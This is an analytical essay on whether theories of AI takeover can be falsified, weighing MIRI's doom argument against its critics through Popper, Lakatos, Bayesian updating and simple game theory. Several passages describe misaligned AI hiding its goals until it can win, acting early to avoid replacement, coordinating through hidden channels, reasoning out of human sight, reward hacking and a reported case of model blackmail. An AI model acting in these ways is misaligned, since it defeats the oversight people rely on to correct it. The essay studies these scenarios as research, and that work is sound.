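# Testing theories of AI takeover: whether game-theoretic predictions about power can be falsified, and what evidence would tell rival accounts apart

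## The dispute and the terms it uses

Theories of AI takeover are arguments that developing advanced artificial intelligence will leave AI systems, rather than people, in control of humanity's future. Related arguments predict that a handful of people will use AI to gain the same kind of control. Philosophers and AI researchers have debated these ideas since well before chatbots arrived. Part of the debate is now about whether anyone could find out that such a theory is wrong before the predicted takeover would happen.

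The starkest prediction comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has worked on the problem for two decades. *The Problem*, by MIRI's research leadership, puts the chance of human extinction at "upward of 90%" unless governments respond aggressively and soon. MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky and president Nate Soares made the same case in a 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The book is about superintelligence, AI that far surpasses humans at almost every mental task. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, quotes their thesis that if anyone builds such a system with anything like current techniques, "then everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die."

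The reasoning is roughly as follows. A system that can finish long, difficult tasks has to keep pursuing its target despite obstacles, much as the chess engine Stockfish keeps playing to win after unexpected moves. This requires only persistent steering toward an outcome, not feelings. Developers cannot reliably choose the target, because training shapes a system's outward behaviour and gives them no dependable way to check which goal produced it. People who might switch the system off or change its goal are obstacles too, and a system much smarter than they are would have both a reason to get them out of the way and the means to do it.

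Critics answer that this theory makes no predictions anyone could check before a takeover. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) call it "functionally unfalsifiable" in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. Kraus, whose view falls between the two sides, finds the book's case unproven because nobody knows how hard it is to give a superintelligence the goals its makers intend (the alignment problem), whether a system with the wrong goals would win, or what the world will do in the meantime.

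Opinions vary widely on how likely an AI catastrophe is. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a review of the philosophical arguments, Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024) describe a small but vocal group who treat extinction as the default outcome. They also cite the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070 at more than 10%, and others who doubt the risk is that large. They advise reading the arguments as aiming for plausibility rather than proof.

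### Takeover and power concentration

An AI takeover occurs when AI systems gain decisive control over humanity's future against human wishes, whether by force, by deception or gradually. Power concentration occurs when a small group of people or organisations gains control that others can no longer check or reverse. A takeover by force or deception requires AI systems to act against the people who run them, whereas power can concentrate in a few people because the systems obey.

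Power is already concentrated. Hadshar writes in *Extreme power concentration* that almost six billion people live in countries without free and fair elections, and that the three richest men have a combined wealth of over $1 trillion. But power is still spread widely enough for people to push back, and its concentration becomes extreme when they no longer can. An interview with Hadshar by 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that publishes research on global risks, includes a scenario that requires neither a coup nor a disobedient AI. Voters keep electing whoever offers the best material benefits, and they go along because they are getting rich. Meanwhile, a few oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment behind the scenes and shape what everyone else reads and believes.

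AI systems can gain power without humans losing theirs. Bales (2024) argues this in *AI takeover and human disempowerment* by separating two meanings of "power". Power-to is the capacity to do a broad range of things, and power-over is the ability to get others to do what they otherwise wouldn't. Some power-over is harmless, like that of a basketball coach who directs a team with its consent and for its benefit. Bales calls power-over "domination" when it is illegitimate, and domination always has a loser. But one party can gain power-to without another losing it. For example, a researcher who cures cancer may become rich, and the patients gain as well.

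A tempting argument that AI will take over depends on confusing power-to with power-over. Money, energy and computing help with almost any goal, so AI systems that pursue goals will probably try to get them. That claim is about power-to. Concluding from it that humans must lose power requires switching to power-over, which makes the argument invalid.

Bales thinks better arguments exist, and he lays out two. In the first, AI systems acquire power over people as a means to something else, either to use human labour or to stop humans from interfering. This argument requires AI capabilities to fall within a middle band, because systems that are too weak can't dominate anyone, while systems that are strong enough may not need human workers or be threatened by human interference. Bales calls this band a "Goldilocks zone" and grants that it may not exist. The argument is also simplest if force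 works better than trade, which is far from obvious, because nations often find it cheaper to buy what they want from each other than to take it.

On the second route, AI systems acquire land, energy and factories until too little remains for people, and no one needs to control anyone else. This route doesn't require a Goldilocks zone, and the scope of the systems' goals matters most. A stock-trading system might have the goal of advising on one particular trade within the next minute, which needs few resources. It might instead have the goal of making money, with no limit on how much, when or how, so that it never has enough. Bales treats whether AI systems will develop goals of the second kind as an open empirical question.

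"Disempowerment" covers several different losses. Besides domination, Bales describes incapacitation, in which people lose the ability to build decent daily lives, and disenfranchisement, in which humanity loses its say over where civilisation goes. One of these losses can happen without the others. In one of his scenarios, people keep most of Earth's resources and live well, while AI systems use the rest of the Milky Way to build a civilisation in which humans have no voice. Bales leaves it somewhat open whether this counts as disempowerment. A prediction of "disempowerment" that doesn't specify the kind is therefore hard to test, because the forecaster could claim success in very different worlds.

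He assumes, without arguing for it, that AI systems will gain great power, and asks what would follow. He finds the case for human disempowerment relatively strong if, as Yudkowsky assumes, AI systems are radically capable and have unbounded goals, but he considers the existing arguments for those assumptions speculative.

### Games, payoffs and equilibria

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can make the question of force and trade precise. A game has players, options for each player, and a payoff to each player for every combination of choices. A payoff is a number that represents how much the player values the resulting outcome.

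Suppose the players are a government and an AI system with goals of its own, and each can trade with the other or attack it. The numbers below are invented. In each cell, the government's payoff comes first and the AI system's second.

| | AI system trades | AI system attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Government trades | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Government attacks | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the AI system trades, the government gets 4 by attacking and 3 by trading. If the AI system attacks, the government gets 1 by attacking back and 0 by trading. So the government does better by attacking in either case. The table is symmetric, so the same is true of the AI system. Both therefore attack and get 1 each, although they would have gotten 3 each by trading.

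Mutual attack is an equilibrium here, meaning a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only its own. Mutual trade isn't one, because either side could raise its payoff from 3 to 4 by switching to attack. Game theorists call this structure the prisoner's dilemma.

Bales points out that humans would probably retaliate against an AI system that used force, perhaps with the help of other AI systems, and that war also destroys the gains from trade. If these costs lower each side's payoff for attacking a peaceful partner from 4 to 2, trading becomes the best reply to trading (3 against 2), while attacking remains the best reply to attacking (1 against 0). The game then has two equilibria, peace and war, and the payoffs alone don't determine which one the players will reach. If the same players meet repeatedly, there can be many more equilibria.

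So changing a single payoff has turned a prediction of certain conflict into "conflict or peace", and nobody can look up the right value. Economists usually infer payoffs from what players do, but there is no superintelligent AI system yet whose behavior they could observe.

The main reason to use game-theoretic models here is that the risk can't be estimated from past cases. An insurer can count fires, but nobody has a record of superintelligent machines. An argument from incentives instead starts from the players, their options and what they want. It applies to a machine as well as to a person or a state, provided that the machine picks its actions to serve its goals.

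Instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different final goals would seek the same means, is attractive for the same reason and doesn't even require a second player. Bales and colleagues give the example of an AI system whose only goal is to prove mathematical theorems. Such a system could still use money to hire research assistants or pay for computers that search for proofs.

Both kinds of argument rely on an assumption about goals instead of a historical record. On this point, Bales and colleagues discuss an objection from the AI researcher Ben Goertzel. He argues that safety depends on the particular goals that future systems develop, and that human intentions, training and technical limits will probably constrain those goals. Something that is useful for most possible goals could still be useless for the goals that real systems develop.

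### Five competing accounts

Five broad views of how all this might go are in competition.

- Misaligned takeover is the account on which AI systems with goals their makers did not intend seize control. Yudkowsky is its best-known proponent.
- Human-led seizure has a few people using obedient AI systems to take power. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, researchers at the think tank Forethought, are leading proponents.
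- Gradual disempowerment involves no seizure. Humans lose influence step by step as economies and states stop needing them, a view that Jan Kulveit, David Duvenaud and their co-authors set out in 2025.
- Negotiated coexistence is the view that humans and AI systems with differing goals can find bargains that are better for both than conflict. The law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein defend a version in which AI systems could own property and make contracts.
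- Normal technology is the account of the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who expect AI to spread slowly, as electricity did, and to stay under the control of people and institutions.

Some of these accounts can be true together. If a general stages a coup with AI soldiers whose goals differ from the general's, the human-led seizure could soon turn into a misaligned takeover. Gradual disempowerment could make a seizure easier by removing the workers and officials who might have refused to cooperate. AI could also behave as a normal technology for thirty years and then stop doing so. Misaligned takeover and negotiated coexistence both assume that humans and AI systems will want different things, and differ mainly on whether force works better than trade. Because the five accounts overlap, their probabilities need not add up to 100%, and evidence against one isn't automatically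 evidence for any particular rival.

### Testable, well supported, worth acting on

People in this debate often confuse three questions about a theory. Whether it is testable depends on what it rules out. Whether it is well supported depends on the evidence and arguments so far. Whether it is worth acting on depends on the same evidence and arguments, as well as the stakes and the downsides of acting.

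Whether a claim can be tested is a separate question from whether there is good evidence for it. A forecast of rain in Paris on a named day next spring is easy to test but has almost no support. Nobody can directly test the claim that an all-out nuclear war would kill hundreds of millions of people, but it has good support from what is known about single weapons.

Both sides of the takeover dispute move quickly from assessing the theory to recommending policy. Barnett and colleagues argue that the theory is untestable and therefore a poor basis for public policy, while MIRI considers extinction very likely and demands rapid government action. Kraus separates the two questions more. He thinks the case for doom is unproven, but that even a "small" chance of extinction is arguably too high. With 8.3 billion people alive, a one per cent chance of extinction means 83 million expected deaths.

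The weak point is the one per cent figure, which needs a basis. MIRI quotes the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton as giving a 10% chance that AI wipes out humanity within 20 years, and elsewhere as putting the existential threat at more than 50%. The two estimates don't cover quite the same question, but the gap between them still suggests that such figures are only loosely tied to anything measurable.

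How much this looseness matters depends on the proposed action. Tighter security at AI companies, one of the measures Kraus discusses, costs fairly little and makes sense even for someone who thinks the risk is small and poorly understood. But Yudkowsky and Soares want an international treaty that would monitor most high-performance AI chips and shut down any research that could lead to superintelligence. To ask for that, they need other people to share something like their confidence, and the usual way to earn that confidence is to make predictions that could have failed.

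## What it means to call a theory of AI takeover unfalsifiable

*MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy* (MIRI, 2024) announced the goal of convincing major powers to shut down development of the most capable AI systems worldwide. Matthew Barnett, later a co-author of *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, objected in an online comment. He put the chance of human extinction from AI this century below 20%, while several people at MIRI seemed to him to put it above 80% unless the world paused. He complained that MIRI's researchers rarely predict anything new about the world before the catastrophe, which makes their theory look unfalsifiable. He argued that a model good enough to forecast the end of humanity with high confidence should also be good enough to forecast something earlier. He added that the record of past technologies makes doom improbable to begin with, so a purely theoretical argument for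 it would have to be very strong.

Yudkowsky's answer to this kind of complaint is that endpoints can be easier to predict than the paths that lead to them. Barnett called that a cop-out, and people replying to his comment argued about it. One defender of Yudkowsky gave the example of a radioactive atom with a half-life of one minute. Nobody can predict when it will decay, but the chance that it survives an hour is 1 in 2⁶⁰, about one in a billion billion. Another pointed to climate projections for 2100, which don't require knowing the weather two months from now. A critic replied that projections for 2100 almost always come with projections for 2040 and 2070, and that an astronomer who expects an asteroid to hit Earth can usually say where it will appear in the sky before then.

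The atom is the better example for Yudkowsky's side, but physicists are sure about the hour only because they have measured the half-life using other atoms of the same kind. Nobody has measured anything comparable for superintelligent systems. Barnett made a similar point about an example from chemistry. He said chemists have strong grounds for expecting a reaction to settle into a particular state, but he had yet to see such grounds for AI.

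In a 2025 essay, Barnett and colleagues use "functionally unfalsifiable" in a narrower sense, for a theory of deep learning, the method behind today's AI systems, that makes testable predictions only about superintelligence. They agree that it would be unreasonable to demand an existing unfriendly superintelligence as proof. Philosophers of science understand falsifiability in several ways, and whether the label fits Yudkowsky and Soares's theory depends on which one is used.

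### What the theory rules out

The philosopher Karl Popper held that a scientific theory must rule out some possible observation. According to EBSCO's *Falsifiability rule*, a test is meaningful only if it has a real chance of refuting the theory. For example, "all swans are white" rules out seeing a black swan, but "there is a black swan somewhere" rules out no observation, because the search can always go on longer. A theory's empirical content is the set of possible observations it rules out.

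"AI will take over someday" is like the second swan claim, since no number of years without a takeover contradicts it. Adding a date, as in "AI will take over by 2040", makes the claim falsifiable, because it would be wrong if humans were still in charge in 2041. Claims about what AI *can* do have the same weakness as claims without a date. MIRI's first blog post, from 2007, implied that an AI could make money, be charismatic and cure cancer. A participant in the 2024 thread thought these predictions had aged very well, but pointed out that an uncharismatic chatbot in 2025 wouldn't have refuted the one about charisma.

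The thesis of Yudkowsky and Soares's book rules out a world in which someone has built superintelligence with current techniques and people are alive and well decades later. So the theory is falsifiable in Popper's logical sense, and the essay's argument depends heavily on the word "functionally". But the decisive test would require building superintelligence, which the theory predicts would be catastrophic.

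Barnett and colleagues think the theory should rule out much more than this. In November 2025 they observed that millions of people use AI systems every day, in situations that never came up in training, and "rarely, if ever, catch such AIs plotting to kill everyone". They add that the theory "would most naturally predict" such plots. This seems to conflict with the complaint that the theory is unfalsifiable. If the theory predicts visible plots and nobody sees any, it has failed a test, so it is falsifiable. The two complaints are compatible only if they are about different versions of the theory, one on which misaligned systems show their goals now and one on which they don't.

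### The assumptions between a theory and an observation

The physicist Pierre Duhem and the philosopher W. V. Quine pointed out that scientists never test a theory by itself. To get an observable prediction O from a theory T, they also need auxiliary assumptions A, for example about the instruments or the surrounding conditions. If O fails to appear, they can deduce that T and A aren't both true, but not which one to give up.

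The claim that current training methods produce systems with goals their makers didn't intend does not, by itself, predict anything about what a chatbot will do tomorrow. If we also assume that a system acts on unintended goals whenever it gets the chance, the claim predicts frequent open misbehaviour, so the good conduct of most chatbots is evidence against the claim and the assumption taken together. If we instead assume that a system hides such goals until it is strong enough to win, the same claim predicts good conduct for now. Yudkowsky and Soares also assume that friendly talk reveals little about a system's goals, because developers trained it to sound friendly.

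Barnett and colleagues reply that one could explain away anybody's behaviour like this. A coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office might be generous or might be planning to poison everyone, but nobody takes the poisoning theory seriously without specific evidence of a plot. This is a good answer to anyone who treats "the AI could be pretending" as evidence that it is. But people know from long experience that coworkers almost never poison each other, whereas the two sides disagree about how often training produces hidden goals.

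Popper's followers have an answer to Duhem and Quine. According to *Falsificationism Unfalsified*, a defence of Popper, scientists have to test their tests as well as their theories, and should blame an auxiliary assumption only when they suspect it's wrong. So the question is whether anyone can check the assumption about hiding separately.

The assumptions behind the misalignment argument can be tested to some extent. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) sorts several of them by the kind of support they have. One is that a misaligned system would hide its goals until it was confident of overpowering people. For this, the paper lists empirical evidence that current systems have situational awareness, roughly an understanding of what they are and what is happening to them. The rest of the support is the theoretical argument that an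 intelligent system has no reason to reveal its goals when doing so would hurt its chances. The claim that nobody can list all of a system's learned goals also rests on a mixture of evidence and theory, and the paper calls for more work on the theory. The claim that capability grows with computing power and data has held up well so far, but it's uncertain whether the trend will continue to superintelligence.

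The assumption that AI systems would hide their plots can itself be tested. If researchers kept finding that systems behave the same whether or not they believe anyone is watching, the assumption would become harder to defend, and the absence of visible plots would start to count against the theory.

### Predicting new facts or absorbing old ones

Scientists often protect a theory by changing an auxiliary assumption, and sometimes they are right to. The philosopher Imre Lakatos therefore judged whole research programmes over time. A programme has a hard core of assumptions that its members won't abandon, and others that they are free to change. *Bell Meets General Philosophers of Science* (2025) illustrates this with the planet Uranus, which strayed from the orbit that Newton's laws implied. Astronomers kept the laws and predicted an unknown planet, and in 1846 observers found Neptune. The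 programme was progressive, Lakatos's term for one whose changes lead to new testable predictions. If the changes only save the theory, the programme is degenerating. Astronomers later tried to explain Mercury's orbit in the same way, by proposing a planet called Vulcan, but nobody found it.

In much of the essay, Barnett and colleagues argue that the theory is degenerating. They write that Yudkowsky and Soares anticipated neither language models nor how easy it would be to make such capable systems behave in a friendly way, but later maintained that their theory had always been compatible with these developments. Participants in the 2024 thread added that Yudkowsky had expected a small group to write a self-improving program, and had played down both neural networks and the importance of computing power. This complaint concerns a track record that people can look up, and it is more damaging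 than the complaint that the theory has no testable content.

Duncan Sabien, who endorses the book, defends MIRI's record. He writes that MIRI's core predictions about current systems "are being borne out", and mentions emergent drives, deception, hacking and brittle proxies. But for Lakatos, a prediction counts in a theory's favour only if it was new. A commenter on the essay by Barnett and colleagues traced one of these problems, collecting reward without doing the intended task, to a 1998 paper. The paper describes a program trained to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. The researchers rewarded it for driving towards the goal but forgot to penalise it for driving away, so it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point. In a 2004 paper, a Lego robot that was supposed to follow a track learned to collect reward by going back and forth along one straight section.

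These examples weaken MIRI's claim to have foreseen what researchers now call reward hacking. They don't settle who first predicted deception, or whether anyone else expected the bicycle problem to persist in systems that can write software. Settling those questions would require dated texts with predictions specific enough to have been wrong. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes that the field adopt preregistration, with researchers recording what they expect before they see the result. Hardly anyone did this for the older predictions, so both sides now argue about how to read old essays.

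### One theory or a pair of rivals

A forecaster with a milder version of MIRI's views raised a different objection in the 2024 thread. He held that falsifiability is a property of a pair of theories. Calling X unfalsifiable is shorthand for saying that X and its rival Y make the same predictions, so Y is just as unfalsifiable. On this view, Barnett should have said that the doom theory and its more optimistic rivals predict the same things until it's too late, which is unfortunate for everyone but doesn't make the doom theory less plausible.

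Another participant defended the ordinary definition, on which a theory is falsifiable if some observation would contradict it. Suppose theory X implies that the sky is green, theory Y implies that it isn't, and theory Z allows either. Looking at the sky will refute X or Y, but no observation can refute Z. The forecaster's definition misses this obvious flaw in Z, because all three theories make different predictions and so no pair of them counts as unfalsifiable.

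The forecaster replied that people notice the problem with Z because they implicitly compare it with a rival. Suppose a blue sky has a probability of 0.5 under Z and 1 under a rival theory, W. Seeing a blue sky then doubles the odds of W against Z. No observation refutes Z outright, but Z becomes less likely relative to a more specific theory each time that theory's predictions come true.

The ordinary definition is useful for identifying theories that are compatible with everything, whichever rival they are compared with. The pairwise definition helps people decide where to look for evidence, and it explains why critics and defenders of MIRI remember its record so differently. People worried about AI made many testable predictions against those who thought human-level AI wouldn't arrive in their lifetimes or would always be a passive tool. They made far fewer against people who also expect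 powerful, independent AI agents but think things will turn out well.

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) found a similar pattern in public debate. In *Why They Disagree*, they used language models to extract chains of reasoning about AI from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast, then compared optimistic and pessimistic arguments about existential risk. Claims about present facts made up 38.6% of the premises, but only 19.0% of the underlying disagreements were about such facts. Claims about causes accounted for 40.1% of those disagreements and forecasts for 25.7%. Podcast guests aren't a representative sample, and language models did the sorting, though human reviewers found few problems with the extracted arguments. Still, the result suggests that the two sides mostly accept the same facts about the present, and that more facts of this kind won't move them much.

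### How much an observation should count

Popper's test is also too strict for theories that deal in probabilities. If a theory gives an event a 90% chance and the event doesn't happen, that counts against the theory but doesn't contradict it. One participant in the thread noted that mainstream cosmology gives almost any observation at least a tiny probability, so it would also be unfalsifiable on the strictest reading of Popper's test.

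Bayesian reasoning replaces the yes-or-no question with a matter of degree. The likelihood ratio is the probability of an observation if the theory is true, divided by its probability if the theory is false. The theory's odds after the observation are its odds before, multiplied by this ratio. If the ratio is 1, the observation leaves the odds unchanged.

Suppose someone gives a takeover theory a probability of 0.20, so the odds are 1 to 4. A piece of evidence has a probability of 0.6 if the theory is true and 0.3 if it is false. The likelihood ratio is 2, so if the evidence appears, the odds double to 2 to 4, a probability of 0.33. The table also covers the case where the evidence doesn't appear.

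| | Theory true (0.20) | Theory false (0.80) | Total | New probability of the theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence appears | 0.20 × 0.6 = 0.12 | 0.80 × 0.3 = 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.12 ÷ 0.36 = 0.33 |
| Evidence does not appear | 0.20 × 0.4 = 0.08 | 0.80 × 0.7 = 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.08 ÷ 0.64 = 0.125 |

Before looking, this person has a 36% chance of ending up at 0.33 and a 64% chance of ending up at 0.125. The weighted average is 0.12 + 0.08 = 0.20, which is their starting confidence. The two are always equal, a rule called conservation of expected evidence. So if one result would raise someone's confidence, the opposite result has to lower it.

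A critic in the thread used this argument against MIRI, whose researchers seem to have become more confident over the years. If an observation made them more confident, its absence would have made them less confident, so the theory was testable all along. They can't also maintain that nothing observable today bears on it. The same reasoning applies to the book's online appendix, where Yudkowsky and Soares list cases such as Claude Opus 4 resorting to blackmail and ChatGPT becoming sycophantic after an update. They write that these cases look just like what their theory predicts. If so, a run of models without such behaviour should have made them less confident in the theory.

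Someone who became more pessimistic by working through arguments doesn't have to offer a prediction, because people can also change their minds by thinking. A mathematician can fail to know a theorem on Monday and know it on Tuesday without having observed anything new. One pessimist in the thread instead reported changing his mind because he kept seeing others give bad reasons for their views, and he predicted that the field would continue to lack a clear theory of alignment. That prediction could turn out to be false, although it's about researchers rather than AI.

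The rule doesn't require the two possible updates to be equally large. Suppose the probability of seeing a friendly chatbot is 0.95 if the takeover theory is true, because developers train for friendliness, and 0.99 if it's false. If the theory starts with a probability of 0.20, seeing a friendly chatbot lowers that only to about 0.19, while seeing an openly hostile one raises it to about 0.56. With numbers like these, Yudkowsky and Soares can consistently treat friendly talk as weak evidence against the theory, but they can't dismiss it entirely. Critics who count good behaviour against the theory must likewise count bad behaviour in its favour.

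### What "AI will be fine" rules out

Taken literally, "AI will never take over" is easier to falsify than "AI will take over someday", because a single takeover would refute it. That doesn't help in practice, because nobody could use the information by then. The optimists' theory therefore also has to predict something people can check earlier, as Barnett demanded of MIRI.

Some versions do make predictions that evidence could contradict. Barnett and colleagues expect a long period in which AI systems can resist control in some circumstances but not in others, and in which developers find problems and correct them. This rules out a sudden jump from harmless to unstoppable. A dangerous fault that got worse through several generations of models while developers kept trying to fix it would also count against their account.

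The arguments that Koçak and colleagues extracted contain other examples. The AI researcher Yann LeCun argues that breakthroughs will spread quickly through the industry, so no single actor will gain a lasting decisive advantage, and that personal AI assistants will block manipulative messages from other AI systems, much as a spam filter does. Events could show both claims to be wrong within a few years. By contrast, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy concludes that nobody can guarantee permanent control over a superintelligence, just as nobody can build a perpetual motion machine, and even a thousand years of safe operation wouldn't contradict that. LeCun's overall conclusion, that the risks are overstated and manageable, is much harder to test than his premises. He also expects a cat-and-mouse game between technology and countermeasures, and it's unclear how bad an accident would have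 to be to count against that view.

MIRI's defenders also accuse critics of revising their own views to fit the facts after the event. According to the forecaster in the thread, most people first denied both that human-level AI was coming and that it would kill everyone if it came. As evidence accumulated, they accepted the first claim, still denied the second, and then complained that the doom theory was unfalsifiable. This doesn't show that any particular critic changed position, because "most people" includes many who never held the earlier view. But a critic who said in 2015 that such systems were a century away also has to explain the change.

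### Why an untestable claim can still be true

An unfalsifiable claim can still be true. If nobody can test a claim, nobody can test its denial either, so a rule that untestable claims are false would make both false. Some unfalsifiable statements are true by definition, such as Econlib's example of the accounting rule that assets equal liabilities plus equity. The economist Thomas Schelling responded "I don't care" to the textbook view that such statements aren't science.

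The takeover theory, which isn't true by definition, is more like a claim about the world that can't be tested for practical reasons. According to a common view of the far future, all distant galaxies will have faded from sight in about 100 billion years. Astronomers living then would see only one galaxy, surrounded by darkness. If one of them proposed that billions of others existed, the proposal would be correct, but no telescope could support it.

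Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024), in *Extinction Risks from AI*, consider whether AI risk could be like this. They study the hypothesis that virtually any goal, pursued to the extreme, results in human extinction. They take no position on whether it's true. Testing it directly would be reckless unless we were already confident it was false. Even indirect tests usually require building powerful AI, which is itself dangerous if the hypothesis is true. That leaves theoretical models, so they ask what a model would need to contain to be informative.

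A model used to test a theory of AI takeover can't treat human values as built-in labels, so a toy world where the agent chooses between buttons marked "help" and "harm" is useless. The agent must be able to take apart almost anything in its environment, and human extinction must be a possible outcome. The agent also needs some way around its restrictions, such as copying itself or acting through other people. The designers must have at least tried to make the model resemble reality. A perfect simulation of the world would meet all these requirements, but nobody could work out the best strategy in it and prove the answer. Models simple enough for people to solve leave out the features the argument depends on.

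Kovarik and colleagues conclude that AI extinction might be invisible to current scientific methods whether or not the risk is real. That is a reason not to dismiss the theory for lack of tests, but it doesn't support 90% confidence in the theory either. Such confidence has to come from the arguments themselves or from a high starting probability, and Barnett's starting probability is low. According to the paper, researchers may still be able to make progress on smaller questions by splitting the problem into independent parts and studying each one with a model simple enough to solve.

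## Whether evidence gathered before a catastrophe can test the theory

If the decisive test is too dangerous to run, a lot depends on what the safe tests can show. Yudkowsky and Soares think they show too little, and they explain why in *A Closer Look at Before and After*, an online supplement to their book. Their argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. At first, AI systems are too weak to kill everyone or to stop people from changing their goals.
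2. Past some level of capability, an AI system or a group of them could do both.
3. Engineers can safely test their alignment methods only before that level, because a failed test after it leaves nobody to learn from it.
4. A system that really could win faces a different choice from one that couldn't, so it may behave differently.
5. Therefore, methods that passed every test before the threshold may still fail after it.

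Most of the disagreement is about the fourth premise. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate it with a coworker, Bob, who is being considered for dictator of the country. In their example, making Bob the mock dictator of a town first is a poor test, because the townspeople are watching and can still beat him up. As a real dictator he could order the army to intimidate parliament, which is very different from abusing pretend power in front of the townspeople.

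Researchers could try to fake an opportunity to take over by convincing an AI system that it has a weapon and training it not to use it. But this would train only a system that wasn't smart enough to see through the trick. They could also try to read the system's internal states and predict what it would do with real power. That requires a theory of how its mind will change as it becomes superintelligent, which nobody can test beforehand either.

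The supplement also has a story in which aliens offer Earth great wealth for making an interstellar delivery, but will destroy Earth if the delivery fails. Physicists who have just discovered Newton's laws have a huge body of successful predictions and almost no evidence against the laws except small anomalies such as Mercury's orbit. Their delivery would still fail, because Newton's laws break down near the speed of light.

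The story shows that a well-tested theory can fail outside the range where people tested it, but not how often this happens. A commenter who has argued with Yudkowsky about this pointed out that a machine built in America usually works in Australia. Carlsmith (2024), in *On first critical tries in AI alignment*, notes that even a sip of bottled water is a "first critical try", since the drinker can't learn from a deadly poisoning, but nobody worries because poison is so unlikely. Engineers landed people on the Moon at the first attempt after practising under similar enough conditions. It is sound to conclude that the methods *may* fail, but concluding that they "will almost certainly fail" takes a further argument that the safe conditions are too different from the dangerous ones.

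Yudkowsky's own pessimism also depends on how immature he thinks the field is. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), he compares alignment to the early design of neural networks. For decades, most researchers built them with a complicated function called a sigmoid, until others found that taking the larger of x and 0 worked much better. He thinks people could solve alignment with a hundred years and plenty of retries, but he expects them to make the first critical attempt with methods as immature as the sigmoid was.

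### Gradual progress and the first untested case

Barnett and colleagues question whether there is a sharp line between before and after. They expect AI systems to go through a stage where, like Microsoft, they can't take over the world but can't easily be switched off either. They argue similarly that genetically enhanced humans could easily defeat everyone else after many generations, but that people would have had many chances to notice problems before then. They also point out that OpenAI made its models far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 by releasing them and fixing the problems that appeared.

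An alignment researcher takes this further in *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, arguing that AI will pass the human level in different skills at different times, and that people will have AI help with their defences. In the researcher's version of the story, Bob starts as an intern, manages a team, and then runs a real town and a real province. To fool everyone, all the Bobs would have to hide their intentions perfectly while still making mistakes at everything else. The researcher accepts that people might explain away a series of growing failures, but then humanity would have "had many shots and missed them all", which is different from having only one.

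Yudkowsky and Soares reply that their concerns don't depend on speed. They suspect that machine intelligence has thresholds but call this a guess, and the AI that causes the catastrophe in their book isn't far beyond human level. They compare AI systems to dragons that people are trying to enslave. The dragons will roast their captors once they mature, no matter how slowly they grow. Barnett and colleagues object that nobody knows anything about raising dragons, so the comparison can't show that time doesn't help. A reply in the discussion of the non-review is more precise: "Continuous motion between those points does not change the need to generalize across them." However small the steps, one system will be the first that could win, and nobody will have tested their methods on such a system.

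This is true, but it doesn't show whether the last step is harder than the ones before it. Another commenter in the same discussion makes that question precise by defining X as the level of capability above which AI systems with bad goals can reliably hide them, and Y as the level at which AI systems could take over. If X is far below Y, researchers can catch and study such systems only below X, but their methods have to work all the way up to Y. Slow progress between X and Y would then produce many generations of models that all look fine.

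If AI systems become capable of a takeover before they become good at hiding, researchers would probably have caught weaker systems trying. Smooth progress is compatible with either order, so the dispute about continuity is partly about which ability comes first.

Whether a system would act early also depends on its motives. The non-review calls it implausible that one model would "lie in wait" so that a later model could act. A system that expects its developers to replace it with one that has different goals has a reason to act early, even if its chance of success is only 10%. A failed attempt would warn everyone. But a system that doesn't care whether it or its successor takes over can wait.

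The AI 2027 forecast, a fictional scenario about a race between AI companies, describes a gradual path that ends badly. S.K.'s line-by-line commentary on the essay by Barnett and colleagues uses the scenario against them. In it, a company improves its systems one generation at a time, from Agent-0 to Agent-4. Agent-3 is already misaligned, but nobody notices because it no longer reasons in text that people can read. The scenario can only show that such a path is conceivable. AI 2027 also concedes that things would look considerably better if AI systems still did their thinking in mostly honest English, and researchers can check whether they do.

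More time would probably help with things other than detection, such as security and research into how models work. One commenter on MIRI's *The Problem* estimated that a three-year period with nearly human-level systems would make takeover about a third as likely. This is only one person's guess, but if it's right, the speed of progress affects the risk of takeover.

There may also be more than one threshold. Carlsmith distinguishes four situations in which AI systems could disempower humanity:

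| Situation | What it would take for humans to lose | How people might avoid the situation |
|---|---|---|
| One system could win alone | That system tries | Keep the rest of the world strong enough to stop any single system |
| Several systems could win by coordinating | All of them choose to work together | Rely less on AI agents to restrain each other, and cut off hidden channels between them |
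| Several systems could win without coordinating, if they acted within a short period | Many seek power at around the same time, for example during a war | Hard to avoid, since blocking communication isn't enough |
| Several systems could win without coordinating over a long period | Many seek power, and people fail to correct each case in time | Use the extra time to notice and correct each attempt |

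Carlsmith thinks people may be able to prevent the first situation altogether, but he expects that if development continues unabated, some group of AI systems will eventually be able to take over by coordinating. This is because people will probably need powerful AI agents to keep other powerful AI agents in check. If so, testing each system separately would miss the failure that matters, in which the agents doing the checking cooperate with the ones they are meant to check.

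### Predicting the end without the route

Even if tests before the threshold reveal little, Yudkowsky could still be right that the outcome is easier to foresee than the route to it. People do make such predictions successfully, and the four examples raised in the debate succeed for different reasons.

An amateur who plays Stockfish will lose, although nobody can say which moves the engine will make. Ratings calculated from past games support this prediction. Under the standard Elo system, a player rated D points above an opponent has an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400)), where a win counts as 1 and a draw as half. A 400-point lead gives 0.91, and an 800-point lead gives 0.99. The prediction also relies on knowing that Stockfish is trying to win and that both sides start with equal pieces. If the engine starts without its queen and rooks, the ratings are no longer a good guide.

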